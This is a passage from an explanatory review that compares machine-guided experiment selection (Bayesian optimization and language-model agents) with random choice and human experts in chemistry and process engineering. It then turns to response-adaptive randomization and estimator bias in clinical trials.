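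Luck can badly distort a comparison when a laboratory runs only one campaign per method. Suppose a chemist runs two random campaigns towards a rare target and labels one of them "machine-guided". The chance that the labelled campaign finds the target at least *r* times faster is about 1/(1 + *r*), so it will look at least twice as fast one time in three, and at least six times as fast, the median speedup in the review, one time in seven. Averaging over many campaigns removes most of this luck, but few laboratories can repeat a physical campaign that often. The experiment counts also usually leave out the runs that researchers used to set up the equipment and decide the range of each setting.

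Physical campaigns expose faults that other tests miss. In the contact-angle campaign of *La Agente Óptima*, where the target was 65 degrees, the first program recorded every failed measurement as 180 degrees. One failure was a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the equipment could not make. The optimizer treated it as a very poor result, and its next eight suggestions all had less than 20% ethanol. Later, a slight shift in a backlight spoiled two measurements at 30% to 36% ethanol, close to the best mixtures found so far, and the same rule steered the optimizer away from that range. The agent eventually fixed this by treating failures as missing data.

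### Replays and simulations

Most comparisons are replay benchmarks, in which the algorithm picks rows from a table of finished experiments and sees each result only after picking it. Replays require no new experiments, so researchers can repeat them dozens of times, and the researchers already know which row is best.

Rohr and colleagues tested search methods on four tables, each with 2,121 metal oxides made from six elements mixed in steps of 10%. The goal was to find the top 1% of catalysts for producing oxygen from water, or 21 oxides per table. They ran 50 searches per method, each starting with two random picks. Random choice needs about 96 picks on average to find the first of the 21 and about 1,060 to find half of them, so an algorithm can save far more picks when the goal is to find many good catalysts.

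In the best case, machine choice was about 20 times faster than random choice, but the speedup depended heavily on the surrogate model. The random forest and the Gaussian process consistently chose from the best quarter of the remaining oxides after about 40 picks, while an ensemble of linear models needed nearly 300. The goal also mattered, because methods that avoided poor oxides collected little data on them and predicted the full dataset less accurately.

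Researchers have also used the crossed barrel data as a replay table, for which Adesiji and colleagues list acceleration factors of 2 to 8 against random sampling, far below the factor of 56 against the grid. For the stricter goal of finding 80% of the toughest 30 designs among the 600, the gain depends on the model's length scales. Random sampling needs about 480 tests. A Gaussian process with one length scale for all four settings needs about 170, a factor of 2.8, and one with a separate length scale for each setting needs about 75, a factor of 6.4.

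Factors for the same target multiply, so the second Gaussian process is 6.4/2.8 = 2.3 times as fast as the first. For a laboratory that already uses an optimizer, this kind of figure matters most. In another replay of the barrels, researchers combined several Gaussian processes with different length scales instead of estimating a single length scale from the data, and found the best design in 40% fewer runs.

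Replays leave out several difficulties of real work:

- **Choices off the list.** The algorithm can pick only what somebody has already tried, so a table with runs at 80 and 90 °C cannot reward a good choice of 86 °C.
- **Noise.** Every row normally has one fixed result, so a lucky reading counts as a genuine optimum, and repeating the run cannot expose it.
- **Failures and constraints.** Nothing breaks or runs out, and nothing is unsafe.
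- **The choice of range.** Whoever built the table decided which solvents and temperatures to include, often the hardest part of the problem.

Replays can also understate the machine's advantage. Suppose an earlier optimizer produced the table by testing 100 of the 600 barrels, including 25 of the toughest 30. A random pick from the table has a one in four chance of being among the toughest 30, compared with one in twenty for a random pick from all 600, so random choice will look much better than it is.

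Some researchers fit a model to a table of experimental results and let the algorithm query the model, so it can choose conditions between those in the table. Fitted models tend to be smooth, which favors optimizers that assume smoothness. Other tests replace the experiment with a physics simulation or a formula, which can be run any number of times but may be much simpler than the laboratory experiment. In one simulation of gold and silver nanoparticles, an algorithm needed 27 steps to match what random search achieved in 200. The speedup can vary between problems even for a single program. Another group's software was 3 times as fast as random search on one problem and 15 times as fast on another.

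### Language models against optimizers

MacKnight and colleagues replayed their six tables of completed reactions to test how useful a language model's knowledge of chemistry is. The tables cover carbon–carbon and carbon–nitrogen couplings, amide formation and a late step in making a complex drug-like molecule. The researchers compared the language model with random sampling and with Bayesian optimization, for which they tried three acquisition functions.

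On the five tables with a single goal, the best language models matched or beat Bayesian optimization. Their advantage was greatest when there were many options and fewer than 5% of the conditions worked well. Bayesian optimization did better on the sixth table, which asked for a high yield of one product and a low yield of another. MacKnight and colleagues recommend it for such problems, for continuous settings such as temperature, and for unfamiliar chemistry. The advice on continuous settings goes beyond their evidence, because every setting in the six tables came from a fixed list.

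The six tables had already been published, so a language model may have seen the results during training. Akke and colleagues found that hiding the chemicals' names made little difference in their own replays, which suggests that memory isn't the main explanation. But Lei and Cooper's results on a well-known test function suggest that a model can recognize a problem without its name. Even without memorized yields, general chemical knowledge helps on a common reaction, but it may not help on a new one.

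In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) ran the shuffling experiment mentioned earlier on five genetic screens. Each screen covered more than 18,000 genes, of which a few hundred had a strong effect when switched off. The language model picked 128 genes in each of five rounds. The table gives the number of strong genes found by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and the higher score of two statistical methods. The last column is calculated from the size of each screen.

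| Screen | True results shown | Shuffled results shown | Best statistical method | Random choice, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59 | 58 | 148 | 23 |
| IFNG | 79 | 79 | 74 | 33 |
| Carnevale | 44 | 42 | 38 | 34 |
| Sanchez | 32 | 34 | 39 | 33 |
| Sanchez Down | 52 | 58 | 42 | 33 |

Gupta and colleagues also conclude that statistical methods consistently beat the language models. On these five screens, that was true of the two small open models they tested, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than both statistical methods on three. The Gaussian process did very well on the first screen and no better than random choice on the other four. It used gene descriptions produced by small language models, and these descriptions may have captured little of the relevant biology.

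These models are old, and newer ones seem to learn from results. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) finds that a language model adjusting a neural network over a fixed number of trials starts with useful prior knowledge and then changes its decisions in response to feedback.

Combining a language model with statistical methods may work better than using either alone. In *CARE* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 writes a program that scores the untested conditions, and several ordinary statistical rankers together propose a default. A fixed rule decides whether the program's candidate replaces the default. The researchers replayed eight reaction tasks 30 times each, starting with 5 experiments and choosing 10 more, and counted how often a replay found a condition in the top 1%.

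| Method | Successful campaigns out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Language model's program combined with the statistical default | 182 |
| Statistical default alone | 99 |
| Log expected improvement, the best rival optimizer | 85 |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator, the weakest rival optimizer | 39 |
| Random choice, expected | about 34 |

The figure for random sampling comes from 15 draws with a 1% chance each. Random sampling is usually a weak baseline, but one established optimizer barely beat it with only 15 experiments. On the two tasks where the researchers report the rule's decisions, the rule replaced the default only 15% of the time, and letting the program choose every experiment gave worse results. Some of the method's settings are specific to each benchmark, which may inflate its results. The reaction data were also public before GPT-5.4 existed.

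Language models have also chosen which samples to measure. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a plate of 28 small reactions that chemists had already run, with six oxidants at four strengths plus four controls. The agent had to find the well with the most product, and measuring one well by liquid chromatography took about 15 minutes. The researchers replayed the finished plate in 23 campaigns with different limits on the number of measurements.

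The agent typically measured the best well on about its seventh attempt, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. It never found the best well when limited to one or two measurements, found it in two of three campaigns when limited to four, and always found it with a limit of eight or more. When allowed to measure all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only at the 21st measurement.

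Beating random order by an acceleration factor of about 2 is a low bar here, as the researchers acknowledge, and they did not test Bayesian optimization. The best well contained the strongest dose of potassium permanganate. A chemist who began with the strongest dose of each oxidant would have reached it within six measurements, though this plan is easier to recommend in hindsight. The agent could also search the scientific literature, so part of its advantage may have come from published work on similar reactions.

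A comparison can include a strong reference method as well as random choice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests how well language-model agents work out which mechanism drives a reaction, and compares them with evenly spread experiments, Bayesian optimization, and a program that approximates the expected information gain of each candidate experiment. The program shows roughly how much a good calculation could achieve, so a researcher can see how far an agent falls short of it as well as whether the agent beats chance.

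In physical dye-mixing campaigns by Qin and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 needed fewer runs than Bayesian optimization to match a target to within the instrument's stated accuracy. Errors are in units of absorbance.

| Target | Agent's runs to a match | Optimizer's runs to a match | Agent's final error | Optimizer's final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 23 | 34 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
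| 3 | 11 | no match in 48 | 0.010 | 0.029 |

The acceleration factors are 2.1, 1.5 and more than 4. On the second target, the optimizer took longer to reach a match but ended closer to it, so which method looks better depends on whether the chemist wants a quick match or the most accurate one.

The agent's advantage probably didn't come from memorized published data, because the prompt hid that the task was about color. But the comparison covered only three targets, and if the two methods were equally good, the agent would still win on all three one time in eight. The optimizer also used mostly default settings, and tuning them might have closed part of the gap. Ten repeats of all six campaigns would give a much firmer answer, and would take the robot about ten days and cost about $200 in language-model fees.

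## Machine choice against human experts

An optimizer that beats random choice can use its data. Laboratories already employ people who can do that, so the harder test is whether the machine chooses better experiments than they do. Researchers rarely run this test. Of the 33 acceleration factors that Adesiji and colleagues list, only two involve a person. Both are 1.3, compared with a median of 5 over random sampling. Most of the evidence comes from a few contests over two decades in which people and machines worked on the same problem.

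### Yeast genes

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) describes a robot that Ross King's group built to work out which yeast genes encode which enzymes. The group gave it a logical model of the reactions that produce the aromatic amino acids, but left out the links between genes and enzymes. In each experiment, the robot took a strain with one gene disabled, added nutrients and checked whether the yeast grew.

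*Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) describes a yeast strain without the gene YPR060C. The strain did not grow without supplements or with added chorismate, but it grew with added prephenate. Yeast normally makes prephenate from chorismate, so the missing gene probably encodes the enzyme for that step.

The prices of the nutrients varied by orders of magnitude, so the robot estimated what it would cost to finish the job after each possible experiment:

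- expected cost = price of this experiment + average price of the others × expected number still needed

The robot assumes that a hypothesis with probability *p* needs −log₂ *p* more yes-or-no experiments, rounded up. Suppose four genes are equally likely to encode an enzyme, and the other experiments cost 10 on average. An experiment that costs 12 splits the genes two and two, leaving one more experiment either way, for an expected total cost of 22. Another costs 5 and tests a single gene. It has a one in four chance of identifying the right gene and a three in four chance of leaving three candidates, which would need two more experiments. Its expected total cost is 5 + 10 × 0.75 × 2 = 20, so the robot chooses it even though it gives less information on average (0.81 bits against 1).

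The human players were nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. In the passage Craven quotes, King's group found no significant difference between the robot and the best human performance in the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy. The robot's strategy cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Scientific American reported that the robot also spent less than the students.

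This is weak evidence that the two were equally good, because a contest with nine players could detect only a large difference. The campaigns were also short. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* gives a limit of five experiments, which simulations had shown to be enough for most of the genes. If the students played under the same limit, neither side had much chance to build a lead. The robot also worked under ideal conditions, since its model of the pathway was complete except for the genes.

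### Crystals

*Human versus Robots in the Discovery and Crystallization of Gigantic Polyoxometalates* (Duros, Grizou and colleagues, 2017) describes a contest to find which mixtures of starting solutions produce crystals of a wheel-shaped molecule containing 120 molybdenum atoms and six cerium atoms. A robot mixed and heated each solution, left it overnight, and recorded whether crystals had formed.

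Duros and colleagues compared an active-learning algorithm with two PhD students from the group, using random choice as a control. All four started with the same 89 results and chose ten rounds of ten experiments. The researchers asked the students to find the range of conditions that gives the compound. They then trained the same kind of classifier on each resulting dataset and measured how well it predicted crystal formation.

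Two years later, the same group compared three mixed teams with the algorithm alone and with people alone (Duros, Grizou and colleagues, 2019, *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition*). For the mixed teams, the algorithm suggested 20 experiments in each round and a chemist picked ten.

| Player | Crystals in 100 experiments (two runs) | Accuracy of predictions, 2017 | Accuracy of predictions, 2019 |
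|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | – | 68.1% | 66.5% |
| Random choice | 4 and 2 | 68.7% | – |
| PhD students | 26 and 47 | 77.1% | 66.3% |
| Algorithm | 27 and 32 | 82.4% | 71.8% |
| Algorithm and chemist together | – | – | 75.6% |

The second student grew far more crystals than the algorithm did, by taking many small steps outward from conditions known to work. The students also tended to abandon a direction after a few failures. The algorithm moved directly to the predicted boundary between conditions that produce crystals and those that don't, and it continued despite failures. Its successful experiments enclosed about six times the volume of conditions that the students' did. The algorithm was therefore more useful for mapping the conditions that produce crystals, though the second student was better at growing them.

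The contest included only two students, and they differed greatly from each other, so it is weak evidence about chemists in general. The score also measures only the data. The students were not asked to predict which mixtures would crystallize, so whatever they had learned did not count.

The 2019 accuracies are lower because the test changed. Duros and colleagues scored the predictions on 989 experiments, which equals the 89 starting results plus nine runs of 100. They apparently pooled every player's experiments and scored the old solo runs again. On this test, a classifier trained on the students' data did no better than one trained on the starting data alone. Almost a third of the test experiments came from the three teams, so the test was weighted towards conditions that the teams had explored.

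That makes the teams' 3.8-point lead over the algorithm less impressive than it looks, and the lead rests on three team runs and two algorithm runs. Two of the paper's authors appear to have been among the human players, so they may have known what result the group hoped for. The study also lacked a control that ran a random ten of the 20 suggestions, so we can't tell whether the chemists' judgment helped or whether a longer, more varied list did.

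The chemists chose experiments based on the amounts of acid and reducing agent and the ratio of molybdenum to cerium. Too little acid keeps the reduction from working, too much reducing agent takes it too far, and too little molybdenum prevents the wheel from forming. Over the second half of the campaign, the volume of conditions known to give crystals nearly doubled for the teams and grew by about 70% for the algorithm.

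### Fifty chemists and one reaction

The largest contest used a palladium-catalyzed reaction from the synthesis of a drug candidate. Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Reaction Optimization as a Tool for Chemical Synthesis*, first ran all 1,728 combinations of 12 ligands, four bases, four solvents, three temperatures and three concentrations. They then turned the results into an online game. Players picked five experiments a round for up to 20 rounds and saw the real yields after each round. They could not use books, the internet or outside help.

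The 50 players included process chemists, medicinal chemists and engineers at Bristol-Myers Squibb, and students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty at four universities. Their opponent, a Gaussian process with expected improvement, played 50 times, each time starting from five random experiments.

In the first round, people's choices gave yields about 15 percentage points higher than random picks (*p* = 0.0035). The optimizer's average passed theirs within 15 experiments, and its lead was statistically significant after 25. The optimizer reached a yield above 99% in every run. Of the 50 people, 28 came within one point of the best yield and 32 within five.

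The best three combinations all used an unconventional ligand called CgMe-PPh. If only those three came within a point of the maximum, a player choosing 100 experiments at random would have found one of them about 16% of the time. The chemists found one 56% of the time, and most used fewer than 100 experiments.

The comparison is harder to interpret because many players stopped early, thinking they had found the best conditions, and nobody knows what they would have found by going on. Shields and colleagues therefore calculated two extremes. The optimizer was clearly better if those players would never have improved, but the averages were statistically indistinguishable if all of them would have reached 100% yield in the next round. The true difference lies between these extremes, probably much nearer the first, because players who had missed the right ligand had no particular reason to try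 it next.

In the paper's *Peer Review File*, one referee recommended rejecting the first version, partly because the search was too easy. Real chemists face millions of combinations, whereas this search covered only 1,728, all of which the researchers had already measured. Shields and colleagues answered that they needed a complete table to do the statistics. They also added optimizations of two other reactions with too many combinations to test in full, and the optimizer found good conditions after trying about 0.02% of them. No chemists competed on those two, so the comparison with human experts still covers only the original 1,728 combinations.

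The referee also objected that the chemists and the optimizer started from different experiments, and proposed giving everyone the same first results. Shields and colleagues instead reran the optimizer from the experiments the chemists had chosen first. These runs began better than those with random starts, but the two averages differed significantly only in rounds 1, 8 and 9. The optimizer therefore did not need a good start, but the test did not show how the chemists would have done if everyone had started from the same results.

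The rules forbade players from sharing results, but nobody checked whether they did. Sharing would have helped the human players, so it cannot explain why they lost.

The referee also doubted that a yield of 99% differs from one of 100%. When the researchers ran another of their reactions twice, they got yields of 59% and 60%. The sounder comparison is therefore how many players came within five percentage points of the best yield, and the optimizer still does better by that measure.

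The objection that matters most for interpreting the contest is that chemists chose the available options. They picked the 12 ligands, leaving out a whole class because of what they knew about the mechanism, and set the ranges of temperature and concentration. Shields and colleagues replied that they had designed the optimizer to work with an expert user. They had also tuned its settings on six earlier palladium-catalyzed reactions. The optimizer lacked the players' knowledge of chemistry, but it benefited from a good deal of chemists' work.

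The second referee recommended publication and valued the game for exposing experts' bias against unfamiliar ligands, which they avoided even when the results gave some reason to try them. The first referee was satisfied with most of the revisions but still had some reservations about the algorithm's novelty.

### Engineers and a simulated chip

Chip makers use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to etch deep, narrow holes in silicon dioxide. Engineers choose the pressure, power, gas flows and temperature largely by experience, and one test on a real wafer costs more than $1,000. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) replaced real wafers with a physics-based simulator that has 11 settings. The simulated hole has to meet six requirements.

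A player paid $1,000 for each recipe and another $1,000 for each batch, and tried to meet all six requirements at the lowest cost. Kanarik and colleagues tried 35,000 random recipes and estimated a success rate of 0.003%, which must be based on about one success.

Six process engineers with PhDs played, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. All improved quickly at first, then slowed as they struggled to meet all six requirements at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. The best of them finished for $105,000, which became the benchmark.

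Kanarik and colleagues then ran three kinds of Bayesian optimization 100 times each, starting from 32 recipes spread over the whole range. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the engineer. They let one losing run continue until it succeeded, at a cost of $739,000.

They then combined the engineer's work with the algorithm's. The algorithm received the best engineer's results up to one of five points in the campaign, labeled A to E, and a narrower search range that the engineer had set. It then worked alone. The table shows how often each method finished more cheaply than the engineer.

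| Method | Working alone over the full range | Taking over at point A, the earliest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate with expected improvement | under 1% | 20% |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator | 2% | 43% |
| Gaussian process with a confidence bound | 11% | 42% |
| Random choice | under 0.2% | 13% (narrower range only) |

Handing over from the engineer to the algorithm at point A was still more likely to raise the cost than to lower it. The best handover point was C, where the Gaussian process brought the median total down to $52,000, just under half of what the engineer had spent alone. After C the total rose again, because the engineer's later recipes added cost but gave the algorithm little information that it could not have found more cheaply by itself.

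Much of the benefit seems to have come from the narrower range. Choosing experiments at random within it would beat the engineer 13% of the time, slightly more often than the best optimizer did alone over the full range. That figure doesn't account for what the engineer spent finding the narrower range.

The pricing put the algorithms at a disadvantage. Engineers submitted four recipes per batch on average, at $1,250 a recipe, while the algorithms submitted one at a time, at $2,000 each. A budget of $105,000 therefore covered about 84 recipes for an engineer and about 52 for an algorithm. Choosing in batches would have let an algorithm test more recipes on the same budget, but with less information for each choice. The engineers also saw a picture of every simulated hole, while the algorithms received only the six measurements.

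Other choices favored the combination. Kanarik and colleagues identified point C as the best of five handover points after seeing the results. They found the same V-shaped curve with other engineers, but the saving depended on the pairing of engineer and algorithm, and they say that how to find the right moment in advance is unsolved. The benchmark was also a single campaign by one engineer, who might have spent much more or much less than $105,000 on a second attempt.

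### Smaller contests

Adesiji and colleagues describe a simulation by Nakayama and colleagues in which synthesis temperature was the only setting. Human experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature. Bayesian optimization needed ten, but only with a suitable acquisition function and model settings, which a chemist starting on a new material would have to guess. With one setting, people can plot their results and see where the peak is, so a machine can add little.

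The review's other comparison with a person comes from a search for battery electrolytes with three settings. It lists random search as 1.3 times as fast as human choice, and a Gaussian process as six times as fast as random search. People can evidently do worse than random search, for example by repeatedly returning to a familiar region that does not contain the best design, as some players did with ligands in the game by Shields and colleagues.

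In 2025 MacKnight and colleagues released Iron Mind, a web platform where people, optimizers and language models can run campaigns on the same reaction tables. Its public leaderboard makes it possible to repeat the 2021 game against newer opponents.

### Knowledge early, precision late

The contests with chemists and chip engineers suggest that people do better at the start and machines do better near the end. People begin with knowledge that the machine has to acquire. Chemists' first experiments were better than random choices, and engineers with seven years of experience needed half as much money as those with one year.

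Near the end of tuning, progress is difficult because the settings interact. In the etching game, the engineers changed only one or two settings at a time in 95% of their recipes. For example, raising the pressure by one step might narrow the hole by 3 nanometers but also remove 2 nanometers of the protective mask. Raising a gas flow by one step might restore the 2 nanometers of mask but widen the hole by 1. Either change alone improves one measurement and worsens the other, but together they narrow the hole by 2 nanometers and leave the mask unchanged. An engineer can handle two settings this way, but with six requirements, the right move may involve changing six settings at once, which is hard to see by eye but routine for a statistical model.

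The early lead is worth more when good results are rarer. In the reaction game, about one combination in 600 was among the best, and the optimizer soon made up for a random start. In the etching game, good recipes were about 60 times rarer, and an optimizer without an engineer's guidance usually ran out of money before it found one. The crystal contest shows no such pattern, probably because everyone began with the same 89 results and the aim was to draw a boundary rather than reach a target.

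The design of the games also contributed to the pattern. Kanarik and colleagues adjusted their simulator until it reproduced the known trends of real etching, so the engineers' rules of thumb were bound to work in it. Those rules might fail on a new material. The reaction game used real yields, and the chemists' habits did some harm in it, because many chemists would not have thought of the best ligand.

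Incentives probably mattered late in the games. A chemist who stopped after eight rounds with a yield of 90% lost only a place on the online game's leaderboard. A chemist developing the process for a factory would probably have kept going. The optimizer always used every round it was given, so part of its advantage in the final rounds came from continuing after some chemists had stopped.

The rules also separated expertise from software, which people normally combine. The chemists had to work from memory, although in their jobs they could look up similar reactions, fit a curve to their results or run an optimizer themselves. The optimizers started without any knowledge of chemistry or plasma physics. The early and late leads are roughly what one would expect from contests set up this way.

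Newer systems that pair a language model with a Gaussian process don't fit this description, because the language model has some knowledge of chemistry. If their good early results in simulation carry over to real laboratories, the human lead in the first rounds will shrink. None of the published games described here compared experts using their usual software with a language model paired with an optimizer, which is the comparison that matters now.

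### When expert advice hurts

Experts can also advise an optimizer instead of competing with it. They can give it a starting belief, a search range or a set of results, and any of these can do harm.

Giving an optimizer good starting beliefs can save a lot of work. For the 3D-printed structures in the previous section, the same researchers later built a physics simulation's predictions into the optimizer's prior. Adesiji and colleagues list an acceleration factor of 10 over the same optimizer without those predictions.

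An expert's bad advice does the most damage when the expert is too sure of it. In the running example, yields of 60% and 74% in DMF left the model with a prior of 40 ± 20 for toluene. Suppose the chemist is convinced toluene is a poor solvent and enters 15 ± 5 instead. Even with a cautious multiplier of 3, toluene scores 15 + 3 × 5 = 30, below every temperature in DMF, so the loop never tries it. If toluene at 70 °C gives 85%, the loop would miss it.

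If the chemist has the same low opinion of toluene but is unsure of it, and enters 15 plus or minus 25, toluene scores 90. DMF at 100 °C still scores higher, at about 93, so it is run first. The next run will be in toluene unless the DMF run gives more than about 80%. The chemist's guess is just as wrong as before, but it wastes one or two runs instead of the whole campaign.

A search range is riskier than a belief because the loop never tests anything outside the range, so it cannot use results to correct it. In the etching game, the engineer's range raised the odds that a random recipe would succeed about 90-fold, from 0.003% to 0.27%. But in the ciprofloxacin simulation described at the start, a badly placed range halved the best output. The optimizer cannot distinguish a good range from a bad one while it is running. One safeguard is for the chemist to widen the range if the best results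 lie at or near an edge.

Handing over results is the safest of the three because results are facts, not opinions, but it can still waste money, as it did after point C. An expert's results may also cover the space badly. A campaign that changes one or two settings at a time gives little information about how the others interact, which the optimizer needs near the target. The seeded runs by Shields and colleagues are reassuring, because the chemists' first choices gave the optimizer a better start and did no lasting harm, but those runs used only five results on a reaction that was easy to search.

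### Sharing control

A laboratory can divide the work between person and machine in several ways, which differ mostly in who can overrule whom. In the etching game, the engineer handed control to the machine once and had no further say. In the crystal teams, the chemist chose in every round, but only from the machine's list. This limits the harm a stubborn chemist can do, because every option has already passed the algorithm's test, but it also rules out the chemist's best idea if the algorithm did not list it.

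Some systems ask a human expert to contribute to every cycle. *On-the-fly closed-loop materials discovery via Bayesian active learning* describes an early system, CAMEO, one version of which did this. CAMEO ran at a synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays, where it mapped the crystal structures of a family of materials while searching for the best one. It led to a new material for computer memory. Its cycles took seconds to minutes, so the expert can judge the data but has no time to plan a campaign.

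A person can also take over from the machine. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, an optimizer searched four settings for growing thin films of gallium oxide, and the researchers extracted a rule from its results. An experimenter then followed this rule without an optimizer, tuning temperature, power, argon flow and oxygen flow in that order and fixing each at its best value before tuning the next.

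After 58 runs, the film's disorder, measured optically, had fallen to 183 meV, close to the optimizer's best. The runs changed one factor at a time, a method that can settle on a false optimum when settings interact. It probably worked here because the machine's campaign had already shown how to search. Because of that head start, 58 is not a fair count of the runs a person would need starting from nothing. But a laboratory without a robot could use the rule, unlike a fitted Gaussian process that nobody can interpret.

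In several systems from 2026, such as *La Agente Óptima*, a language model replaces the expert adviser, while a person sets the goal and the limits. CARE, from the previous section, uses a fixed rule to decide when the language model's program may overrule the statistical default. A similar rule would also suit human advisers, since it allows good ideas to be used without letting a run of bad ones control the campaign.

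People may find such a rule hard to accept. Kanarik and colleagues noticed that their algorithms changed many settings at once without explanation, and sometimes ran recipes that looked like a step backward in order to learn from them. Engineers expect steady progress and a rationale for each change, so they would be tempted to step in. Kanarik and colleagues warn that this could raise the cost, but add that holding back does not guarantee success.

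A laboratory can test whether its own experts should choose some of the experiments. In each batch of ten, the chemist and the optimizer each pick five, working from the same results, and the laboratory records who picked which. After ten rounds it has 50 results from each. Each side learns from the other's results, so this compares their picks rather than whole campaigns. It would still show whether the chemist's picks were better in the early rounds and roughly when that advantage ended. The etching study could find this handover point only in hindsight.

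## Adaptive experiments on people

In 1933 the statistician William Thompson proposed a way to assign patients to treatments while a trial's results are still coming in. The probability that a new patient gets a particular treatment equals the probability, given the results so far, that it is the best one. Optimizers now also use this method, called Thompson sampling, to choose batches of chemical experiments. Statisticians call any scheme that changes the assignment probabilities in response to outcomes *response-adaptive randomization*. It is common in online advertising but rare in medicine, where a poor assignment means a patient gets the worse treatment. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reviews almost ninety years of argument about it.

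### Assigning the next patient

Suppose a trial compares treatments A and B, and each patient either recovers or doesn't. At the start, the model treats every recovery rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for both. The trial then repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the posterior for each treatment's recovery rate from the results so far.
2. Calculate the probability that A's rate is higher than B's.
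3. Give the next patient A with that probability, and B otherwise.
4. Record the outcome.

After one recovery on A and one failure on B, the probability is already 83%. After four recoveries out of five on A and two out of five on B, it is 88%. A computer can merge steps 2 and 3 by drawing one random recovery rate from each posterior and choosing the treatment with the higher draw. This works for any number of treatments.

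Because these probabilities swing widely on little evidence, many trials dampen them. If *P* is the probability that A is better, a common formula is

- chance of getting A = *P*^*c* / (*P*^*c* + (1 − *P*)^*c*)

With *c* = 1 this is Thompson sampling, and with *c* = 0 it is a coin toss. Setting *c* to ½ lowers the 88% to 73%. Another option is to increase *c* from about 0 to ½ over the trial, which would give the eleventh of 200 patients a 51% chance of getting A.

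Robertson and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials of 200 patients for each method, with true recovery rates of 25% and 35%.

| Method | Average extra patients on the better treatment | Chance that the worse treatment gets over 20 more patients | Average recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 0 | 7% | 60 |
| Thompson sampling | 95 | 14% | 65 |
| Dampened, with *c* growing to ½ | 50 | 4% | 63 |
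| Allocation that aims to preserve power | 17 | 0.3% | 61 |
| Always the better treatment (impossible in practice) | 200 | 0% | 70 |

In simulated trials of 200 patients, Thompson sampling achieved half of the ten extra recoveries that knowing the better treatment in advance would have brought. But it was twice as likely as equal randomization to send many more patients to the worse treatment. In the middle 95% of simulations, Thompson sampling gave the better treatment to between 9 and 195 patients. The risk of a large imbalance toward the worse treatment shrank as the difference between the treatments grew. Once the better treatment's recovery rate passed about 40%, equal randomization was the method most likely to produce such an imbalance.

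### Why the observed averages are too low

Suppose a treatment works half the time. A doctor tries it once, and tries it again only if the first use succeeds. Half the time the first use fails, and the observed success rate is 0. A quarter of the time both uses succeed, and the rate is 1. In the remaining quarter the second use fails, and the rate is 0.5. The average observed rate is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375, below the true rate of 0.5.

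More uses after a lucky start tend to bring the average back towards the true rate, but an unlucky start is never corrected because no more uses follow. If 1,000 doctors followed this rule and pooled their results, they would see about 750 successes in 1,500 uses, which is the correct rate. The error comes from treating each doctor's short record as an unbiased estimate by itself.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this happens under two mild conditions. A better record must never make the rule less likely to pick a treatment, and the results of a treatment the rule passes over must not affect its choice among the others. The average for every treatment is then too low in expectation, the best one included. The conditions cover Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound. For trials that don't stop early, Robertson and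 colleagues give a formula for the size of the error:

- bias = −(covariance of the number of uses and the observed rate) / (expected number of uses)

In the doctor's case the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of uses is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125, as before.

Real trials have many more patients, and *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials* (Bowden and Trippa, 2015) finds that the bias is usually small. The bias in the difference between two treatments is harder to predict, since both averages are too low by different amounts. The optimizer's curse can also have the opposite effect, inflating the estimate for whichever treatment looks best.

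### Weighting by the assignment probability

The standard correction divides each outcome by the patient's probability of getting the treatment, then averages over all patients, counting those who got something else as zero. An outcome that had a 20% chance of entering the data counts five times, which makes up for the similar outcomes that are missing.

Weighting can't correct the doctor's record, because after a failure the second use had no chance of happening. Suppose instead that the doctor gives the treatment to a second patient with probability 80% after a success and 20% after a failure. On average, the ordinary estimate is now 0.425 and the weighted one is exactly 0.5. But if the first use fails and the doctor tries again and succeeds, the weighted estimate is (0 + 1/0.2)/2 = 2.5, a success rate of 250%. This happens one time in twenty. Weighting removes the bias but occasionally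 produces very large errors, and Bowden and Trippa report that the simple weighted estimator has a large mean squared error.

A bigger sample doesn't fully solve this. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, simulated a trial of a million observations with two identical treatments. The first half assigned them equally, and the second half gave 90% of the places to whichever looked better. A treatment's weighted estimate was about twice as spread out when it got the 10% share as when it got the 90% share. Because the estimates are a mixture of these two cases, they don't follow a bell curve, and the usual confidence intervals are wrong.

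Hadad and colleagues' solution gives less weight to observations from periods when a treatment was unlikely to be assigned, and uses a running prediction of each outcome to reduce the variance. The estimate then follows a bell curve in large samples, even if the assignment probabilities never settle. Weighting cannot help with a treatment that the algorithm stopped assigning after a few patients. *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials* applies similar weights to trials that randomize the same patient several times.

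A Bayesian analysis needs no such correction, since the posterior depends only on the outcomes and who got which treatment. Its intervals have the right coverage on average over the prior, but their coverage can still be poor for a particular true recovery rate. This matters to regulators, who want to know how often an ineffective drug would pass.

### When patients or care change

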